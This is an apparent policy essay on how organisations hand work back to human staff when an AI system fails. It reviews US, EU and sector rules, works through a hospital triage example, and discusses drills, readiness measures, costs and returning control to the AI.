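The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, came closer to a handback requirement than any rule in the table. One of its five principles was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and reach a person if it failed. Organisations should maintain that fallback for as long as they used the system. In time-critical services, including parts of health care, the fallback should be available immediately.

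The Blueprint had no legal force, but in 2024 a memorandum turned part of it into a duty for federal agencies. Agencies whose AI affected people's rights had to let those people choose a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 replaced that memorandum a year later. Under M-25-21, agencies should let people opt out of pilot schemes when possible, but they have no general duty to offer a human alternative.

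Vought's memorandum requires agencies to safely discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. These include testing before use, a fail-safe when practicable, and timely human review with a chance to appeal when appropriate. Agencies must also train and assess the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. This training is little help when the AI has stopped, because there is no output to interpret. A more useful provision requires agencies to assess the effects of both using and not using the AI. An agency could use that assessment to work out what would happen to its caseload during a failure.

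An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the required practices if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This could reward poor preparation. If a benefits agency's system failed a required practice but the agency no longer had enough staff to decide claims without it, the agency could argue that stopping the system would disrupt a critical service, and obtain a waiver to keep it running. The agency would have to publish a summary of the waiver and certify it again each year, so outsiders might at least learn of the problem, but the memorandum gives claimants no rights they could enforce.

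NIST's framework covers continuity more fully. It recommends that organisations decide who can disengage or deactivate a system, show that the system can fail safely, and have contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. Its companion *Playbook* suggests reviewing plans for backup systems so that operations can continue. The framework is therefore another exception to the general pattern, although it is voluntary and the backup could be another machine rather than human staff.

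### Continuity in finance

DORA is mainly meant to keep financial services running. Firms must have continuity plans for their technology and test them at least once a year. Most must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems in those tests. A firm that relies on an outside supplier for an important function also needs an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house.

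DORA has no separate rules for AI, but a bank's fraud model is part of its technology like any other software. A bank that relied on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had only an evening to respond, so an exit plan that assumed months to change suppliers might not have helped. The bank would have needed its continuity plan instead.

DORA's most explicit staffing requirement applies to central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds. They must have a second site with its own staffing arrangements. Other firms can often rely on backup machines, which is reasonable for work, such as payment screening, that people could not do fast enough.

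Financial regulation has begun to link AI rules with resilience rules. The FCA's examples of October 2026 explicitly applied existing resilience rules to AI. Article 26 of the AI Act lets financial firms meet their duty to monitor high-risk systems by following their sector's governance rules. Outside finance, CISA's guidance for industrial equipment covers both AI and a return to manual control, but it is not binding.

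### Transferring control under TS 8200

TS 8200 contains the most detailed vocabulary for transfers of control. A control point is any part of a system's interface that someone can use to control it, such as a switch. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, and the second step can include a confirmation. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes little interruption. ISO/IEC also advises designers to reduce uncertainty on both sides of the transfer and to test whether control is effective.

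Its definitions count an uncertain state as unsafe, so staff who can't tell what a system is doing should not assume that it is harmless. They also describe an atomic operation, which the system either completes or does not perform at all. If the benefits agent and the bank had handled the £400 payment this way, the caseworker would not have had to guess whether it had partly gone through.

Still, a transfer of control in TS 8200 differs from a handback because the new controller takes charge of the AI system, whereas in a handback a person takes charge of the patient or the claim. The definition of a transfer includes a note that it does not entail applying any control. The new controller may also be another machine, so an organisation could follow the specification without involving a person.

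### One requirement for every sector?

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that governments should promote "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, in all uses of AI. In their scheme, AI could handle routine tasks alone but would need human supervision in moderate-risk tasks. In high-risk tasks it could only support people, who would make the final decision. Applied strictly, the limit on high-risk tasks would rule out medical devices that adjust treatment faster than a clinician can. Liu and Xu acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

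A narrower rule on handback could avoid both problems. An organisation whose AI does work that people urgently need would have to state how long each kind of case can safely wait, keep a fallback that can take over within that time, and test it. The fallback would have to be human staff only where they can do the work in time. Sector regulators could set the limits.

One argument for such a rule is that a regulator for one sector may not notice suppliers that also serve other sectors. Another is that some work has no strong outside regulator. An aviation authority can ground an airline, but a government benefits agency may write its own rules and, under M-25-21, grant its own waivers.

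Suppliers also have little reason to solve the problem themselves. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulation start with the features of AI agents that developers have the least incentive to provide. They discuss on-screen controls, and note that laws already require features such as a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Their reasoning applies even more strongly to staffing. A good pause button makes an agent easier to sell, but a supplier gains little by urging customers to keep paying staff who can do the work without the agent.

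One argument for leaving handback to sector regulators is that the time staff have to take over differs widely between sectors. A driver may have ten seconds, a nurse fifteen minutes and a caseworker fifteen days. A single rule covering all three might require only what is "appropriate", which an organisation can claim to have done already. A specialist regulator can set exact requirements, as in the UN rules for automated lane keeping.

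Sector rules can also take effect sooner. The lane-keeping regulation has been in force for years, while the AI Act's high-risk duties have been held up partly by the wait for general standards. A second layer of rules costs money too, and the European Union cited a heavier compliance burden than expected as one reason for its 2026 changes. A hospital that has to prove the same thing to two authorities in two formats has less time to train its nurses.

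These are good reasons not to set one time limit for everybody, but they are weaker reasons to reject a short general duty that lets specialists set the numbers. Without a general duty, a duty about people can be lost when lawmakers move requirements from general to sector law, as the treatment of Article 26 shows. The general duty would add most in public services and little where a regulator already has detailed handback rules, as in aviation.

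This duty might be easier to build on resilience law than on AI law. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires many organisations in energy, transport, health, water and public administration to have business continuity measures. Regulators could state that these measures must cover the loss of an AI system, including the staff needed to take over its work. But NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, and each country decides whether to include local government, so it might not cover a town's housing office.

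## How can an organisation show that its handback works?

A law requiring organisations to prepare for the loss of an AI system would achieve little if a written plan were enough. A hospital can write that its nurses will take over without knowing whether they could. To find out, it has to state exactly what the nurses should be able to do, then look for evidence that they can and evidence that they cannot.

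Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of a safety claim, an argument for it, and evidence for the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines a "defeater" as anything that weakens or invalidates the claim. A defective case can make people overconfident, and such defects have contributed to several aviation incidents.

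An organisation should therefore look for defeaters itself. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team gathers evidence on each defeater. It can set the defeater aside if the evidence refutes it, but has to change the argument or the system if the evidence confirms it. The safety case is complete only when the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

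### A worked case: hospital triage

Suppose an AI system in an emergency department sorts arriving patients by urgency. The department uses the Manchester Triage System, in which a very urgent patient should wait no more than 10 minutes for a doctor and an urgent one no more than 60. The hospital makes the following claim, whose figures are invented:

*If the AI stops at any hour, nurses will start assessing patients by hand within five minutes. For the next eight hours they will keep up with arrivals and give no more than 5 per cent of patients too low a priority.*

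The five-minute limit leaves a very urgent patient half of the permitted wait. The rest of the argument is that the nurses will notice when the AI stops, that enough of them are on duty, that they have the forms and a list of who is waiting, and that they can judge urgency without it.

An organisation can use the rota and a few timed assessments to check whether it has enough nurses to work without the AI. Suppose a nurse needs four minutes per patient with the AI and eight without it, and twelve patients arrive each hour on a busy evening. Without the AI, assessing them takes 96 minutes of nursing time an hour. Two nurses can manage this. One nurse would fall behind by four or five patients an hour, and after four hours about 18 people would be waiting unassessed.

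The hospital has to measure these times itself. In *A preliminary study of a novel emergency department nursing triage simulation*, nurses took an average of 7 minutes 44 seconds per simulated patient, and individual assessments ranged from under 2 minutes to nearly 14. *Electronic and manual registration of Manchester System* (Cicolo and Peres, 2019) found an average of 3.2 minutes on paper and 2.4 minutes with triage software.

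Cicolo and Peres also tested accuracy. They gave ten nurses at a São Paulo hospital four written cases each, first on paper and about four weeks later with the software, which was not AI. The nurses chose the right priority in 72.5 per cent of assessments on paper and 75 per cent with the software, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But they recorded the right vital signs in only 22.5 per cent of assessments on paper, against 60 per cent with the software, mostly because they left some out. The nurses may have done better with the software partly because they had already seen the cases once.

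Three of the 40 assessments on paper (7.5 per cent) gave the patient too low a priority, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 2 to 20 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that its own rate was below 5 per cent, the hospital in the example would need at least 59 test cases with no such errors, or 93 with one.

### What would defeat the claim

If the rota shows that only one nurse on the night shift has ever done triage by hand, the claim is false, and the hospital must train another nurse or limit the claim to daytime. If the list of waiting patients disappears when the AI stops working, the nurses can't start within five minutes, and the hospital needs a whiteboard or a regular printout.

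A real outage can also disprove the claim that handback works. *Major IT outage forced hospitals back to pen and paper, PSA says* (1News, 2026) reports a patient's account of the New Zealand hospital outage of January 2026, which did not involve AI. She said that she and others at Auckland Hospital waited hours for triage, while one triage nurse wrote all her notes by hand and the department filled up. This is only one patient's account, but a hospital that had a similar night would have to explain what it had changed since.

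Some defeaters concern the test itself. Nurses may appear to manage without AI because they are using a different AI on their phones. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports an analysis by the vendor CultureAI, which found that one in eleven users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant switched to another AI tool during a Microsoft 365 outage. About 40 per cent of those who switched used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and employers can't easily see either.

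If the hospital's argument relies on a second AI model, shared equipment could be another defeater. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of a SpaceX data centre, so SpaceX's Grok might be a poor backup for Claude.

### The 72-hour proposal

One proposal, written mainly about chemical plants, would judge any organisation that relies on AI by a single test, which is whether it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. The author distinguishes real fallback from fallback that exists only in slides and risk registers. With real fallback, staff know what triggers a switch to manual work and who may order it, they have practised the procedure, and managers have watched them keep the work within safe limits.

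The proposal also sets a target for the time to safe manual control, which is how long staff need to make the process demonstrably stable without AI. The suggested target for a chemical unit is 30 minutes. Afterwards, the AI would return only as an adviser, while operators ran the unit and compared their decisions with its advice.

The author illustrates the test with an imagined exercise at a plant where AI has helped run a distillation column for three years. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column becomes unstable, and the security team suspects an intrusion. Operators switch the AI off. They lose the display that summarised their safety margins, and the alarms that the AI used to filter now reach them all at once. One junior operator knows only from training slides how to run the column without the AI. The team expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes,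 but it takes much longer.

The author describes the exercise as hypothetical, so the overrun is an assumption. Some of the background is real. AI has controlled individual units at a few chemical plants, including in one 35-day field test, and plants have separate safety equipment that can shut a process down without AI. Research in other fields makes a loss of manual skill plausible, but the author acknowledges that no study has measured it across the petrochemical industry. The 72 hours, the 30 minutes and the advisory period are the author's own recommendations.

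A 72-hour test lets a hospital check nine eight-hour shifts, including three nights, and can reveal problems that appear only after a day or two. On the third day of a simulated IT outage described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*, managers had to consider whether it was still safe to see patients, because doctors could not read the test results that were piling up.

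The same test length would suit other services badly, since a driverless taxi may cause harm within seconds and a claims office mostly after weeks. An organisation would do better to base the length on how long an interruption might last and when harm would begin.

Electricity regulation already has a shorter test whose form an AI rule could copy, though it covers the loss of a control centre rather than of AI. Under WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a standard that became mandatory in British Columbia in 2020, grid operators must be able to switch fully to a backup within two hours. Every year they must test this, record how long the switch took, and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other.

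### Five measures

An organisation could track its readiness with the measures below. The first compares the system's records with a limit, and the others require a drill or a rota check.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of handbacks accepted in time | Handbacks that a person accepted within the limit, divided by all handbacks that began | The log may omit those that nobody accepted |
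| Time to safe manual control | Time from the AI's stop until staff have brought every case within its safe limits and kept it there for a set period | An average hides the slowest shift |
| Error rate without AI | Wrong decisions divided by all decisions checked, while staff work without AI | Easy test cases make it look low |
| Share of staff drilled | Staff who have done the task without AI in the past year, divided by everyone on the rota | A good total can hide an untrained night shift |
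| Backlog after a simulated stop | Extra unfinished cases when the AI returns, and the days needed to clear them | A drill on a quiet day leaves little backlog |

A hospital should report, for each shift, the share of its triage nurses who have practised without AI. Suppose 32 of a department's 40 triage nurses, or 80 per cent, have done so. If the other eight all work nights, the hospital may have nobody ready at three in the morning.

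The hospital should compare nurses' error rate without AI with their rate before the AI arrived. Suppose they now make errors in 4 per cent of cases without AI. If the earlier rate was also 4 per cent, their skill has probably held up. If it was only 2 per cent, practice may bring the rate back down.

Someone who isn't treating patients has to collect the figures. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) was meant to measure staff workload at three Swedish emergency departments when the electronic records failed. One department was so stretched that it could not spare anyone to fill in the questionnaires. Patients' stays lengthened most at that department, so the workload figures were missing where they would have been most useful.

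### Types of drill

| Drill | What it can reveal | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise: staff talk through a failure | Unclear authority, missing contacts, gaps in the plan | False confidence, but no direct harm |
| Simulation: staff handle invented cases | Speed, errors, missing equipment | Staff are away from real work |
| Partial switch-off: one ward, shift or function | Performance with real cases and interruptions | Worse service for some people, though other units can help |
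| Full switch-off: the whole service | Hidden shared dependencies, and whether there are enough staff everywhere | Harm to many people, with few colleagues free to help |

Desk exercises are cheap and can improve decisions. After one at UHN, a hospital group in Toronto, participants concluded that managers should declare a widespread outage early. Exercises can also include bad advice. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes a 40-minute version for television engineers in which a confidently worded AI-generated summary identifies the wrong fault, and the trainee has to check it against other evidence.

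Drills on wards can reveal faulty backup computers that a tabletop discussion would miss. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* reports that during drills on its wards, experts found some backup computers unplugged from the emergency power supply or moved, and others with parts missing.

Simulations on a working ward find such faults too, but real patients can interrupt them. In *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, researchers planned 36 simulated emergencies at four hospitals and completed 30, because real emergencies or acutely ill patients stopped the other six. They found 30 faults in equipment, software and organisation, of which half delayed treatment and all but one were preventable.

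The timing of a switch-off affects what it can show. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned shutdown from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system, taking an average of 18 minutes 40 seconds to complete each one. This is useful evidence about a quiet night, but it gives little indication of how staff would manage on a morning when hundreds of doctors are prescribing.

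Southcoast Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, chose a harder time for its drill, taking its record system offline for two hours from 10 a.m. on a Wednesday, according to This Week Health's *Leveraging DevOps for an Innovation Startup and Crisis Leadership with Jim Feen* (2026). Senior clinical groups knew in advance, but most staff did not. Some practices had stopped taking patients during earlier, announced drills, which defeated the purpose.

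People can find a drill valuable and still perform badly in it. All the Southcoast leaders who answered a survey wanted to repeat the exercise, but the group did not report how many errors staff made or how much longer patients waited. HSCC's *Operation Vital Signs Recap* (2026) similarly reports strong approval from participants in an exercise across the US health sector, but the formal analysis was still under way.

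An organisation can also increase the difficulty of an exercise in stages. In a four-day exercise in 2025, a Missouri Air National Guard unit lost the internet for hours at a time on the first two days and completely on the last two, according to Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack*. The staff could correct some mistakes before the hardest part began.

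None of these drills removed an AI system. No hospital, transport operator or public office appears to have published a test in which it switched off a working AI system and measured how well staff took over. Even simulation before an AI system goes live seems rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found it in only one of 20 studies, and that study tested what 14 doctors thought of the tool, not whether they could take over its work. The colonoscopy studies come closer to a handback test because they measured doctors' results without AI, but nobody had to take over a case partway through. Organisations may have run such drills without publishing the results.

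### Costs and possible harm

A drill can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and the Swedish breakdown gives some idea of how much. The three departments were without electronic records for 96 hours, about half of them unplanned. Patients' median stay rose by 76 minutes at one hospital and by 19 at another, and barely changed at the third. Earlier research has associated crowded emergency departments with more deaths, so longer waits may endanger patients.

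This is a good reason to start with desk exercises and simulations, and to switch off a live system only when staff have done well in both. The hospital should also decide beforehand who can end the drill and when. As a further precaution, the AI system could keep ranking patients during the drill, out of the nurses' sight. A senior nurse would compare its list with theirs and step in if the system had marked a patient as very urgent but the nurses had told that patient to wait. Such a drill would not test a network failure, but it would show how the nurses perform without the system's help, and with much less danger to patients.

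Drills also take staff time. The Johns Hopkins exercise took more than four months to prepare and involved 600 participants and 30 evaluators and controllers. If each person spent four hours on the day of the exercise, the total for that day would be 2,520 hours.

Regular practice in one department takes less time. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes simulator training for clinicians who work with AI, and notes that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours every three years. At that rate, the 40 triage nurses would need a total of 640 hours a year. The AI in the example saves four minutes per patient, which comes to about 3,500 hours a year at an average of six patients an hour. Practice on this scale would therefore use less than a fifth of the time saved.

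Keeping people in reserve is much harder to justify. Having one extra nurse on duty at all hours in case the AI fails would take 8,760 hours a year, two and a half times the hours the AI saves. Those who object that readiness can take more resources than it is worth are right about this kind of reserve. A hospital would do better to identify nurses whose usual work can wait for a day and train them in triage. If it has no such nurses, it can install simpler software as a fallback or leave more of the triage to nurses in normal times. For a service such as appointment reminders, an occasional desk exercise is probably enough.

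Skipping a test also carries risks. Before the Swedish breakdown, clinical staff had suggested a full-scale trial of the new record system, but managers refused, mainly for lack of resources. The system then failed because its servers could not handle the load, a fault that Wretborn and colleagues think a trial would most likely have prevented. The hospital where the length of patients' stays hardly changed had a whiteboard for tracking patients and an extra doctor for triage, while the one with the longest delays had no replacement for its electronic patient list. Three hospitals are too few to prove that these measures made the difference, but a whiteboard is cheap enough to try.

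### Testing the return to AI

A drill that ends when staff have taken over tests only half the process, because control must later be returned. Air Force Times' *What happens if the Air Force’s command center for all its tankers* (2019) describes a 24-hour exercise at the centre that directs US military transport and refuelling flights, about 134 a day. When the computer networks went down, staff worked from printed slides. Lieutenant General Jon Thomas said regaining control of the missions would be as hard as transferring it to other centres had been.

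When an AI system returns to use, the organisation should first check that it is the same system as before. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* lists parts that an organisation may have to restore besides the model, including the documents it searches, its instructions, its settings and its access to other systems. A triage system could restart with the right model but last month's instructions. The hospital can test for this by running a fixed set of old cases through the system and comparing the answers with those it gave before the stop. Someone should also check a sample of the paper records that staff copy into the system, because copying can introduce errors.

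The system should then only give advice for a period. Each nurse records her own priority before she sees the AI's, so that it can't influence her, and a senior nurse reviews the disagreements. The hospital needs to set a standard for success in advance. It might require that the AI has not ranked any very urgent patient as able to wait two hours.

The advisory period has to be long enough to include serious cases. At the São Paulo hospital, 4 per cent of patients were very urgent and 0.5 per cent needed immediate care. With six arrivals an hour, a department with the same mix would receive about six very urgent patients in a day, and fewer than one who needed immediate care. In a week it would receive about 40 very urgent patients and five who needed immediate care. That is still a small sample, so the hospital should add simulated emergencies.

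A hospital should also check that nurses can still reject bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gave clinicians in a simulated unit some deliberately unsafe recommendations, such as sharply increasing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's pressure was already high. The study measured whether the clinicians refused or asked a senior colleague for help. The hospital could run a similar test on triage before it lets the AI rank patients by itself again.

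After a 40-minute network fault that left the software unchanged, a week of advice would be excessive, and the old cases and an hour of close watching might be enough. The full week is easier to justify after a security breach or a change of model, as with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In either case, the drill should include a second failure soon after the AI returns, when the paper forms may already have been put away and the extra nurses may have gone home.
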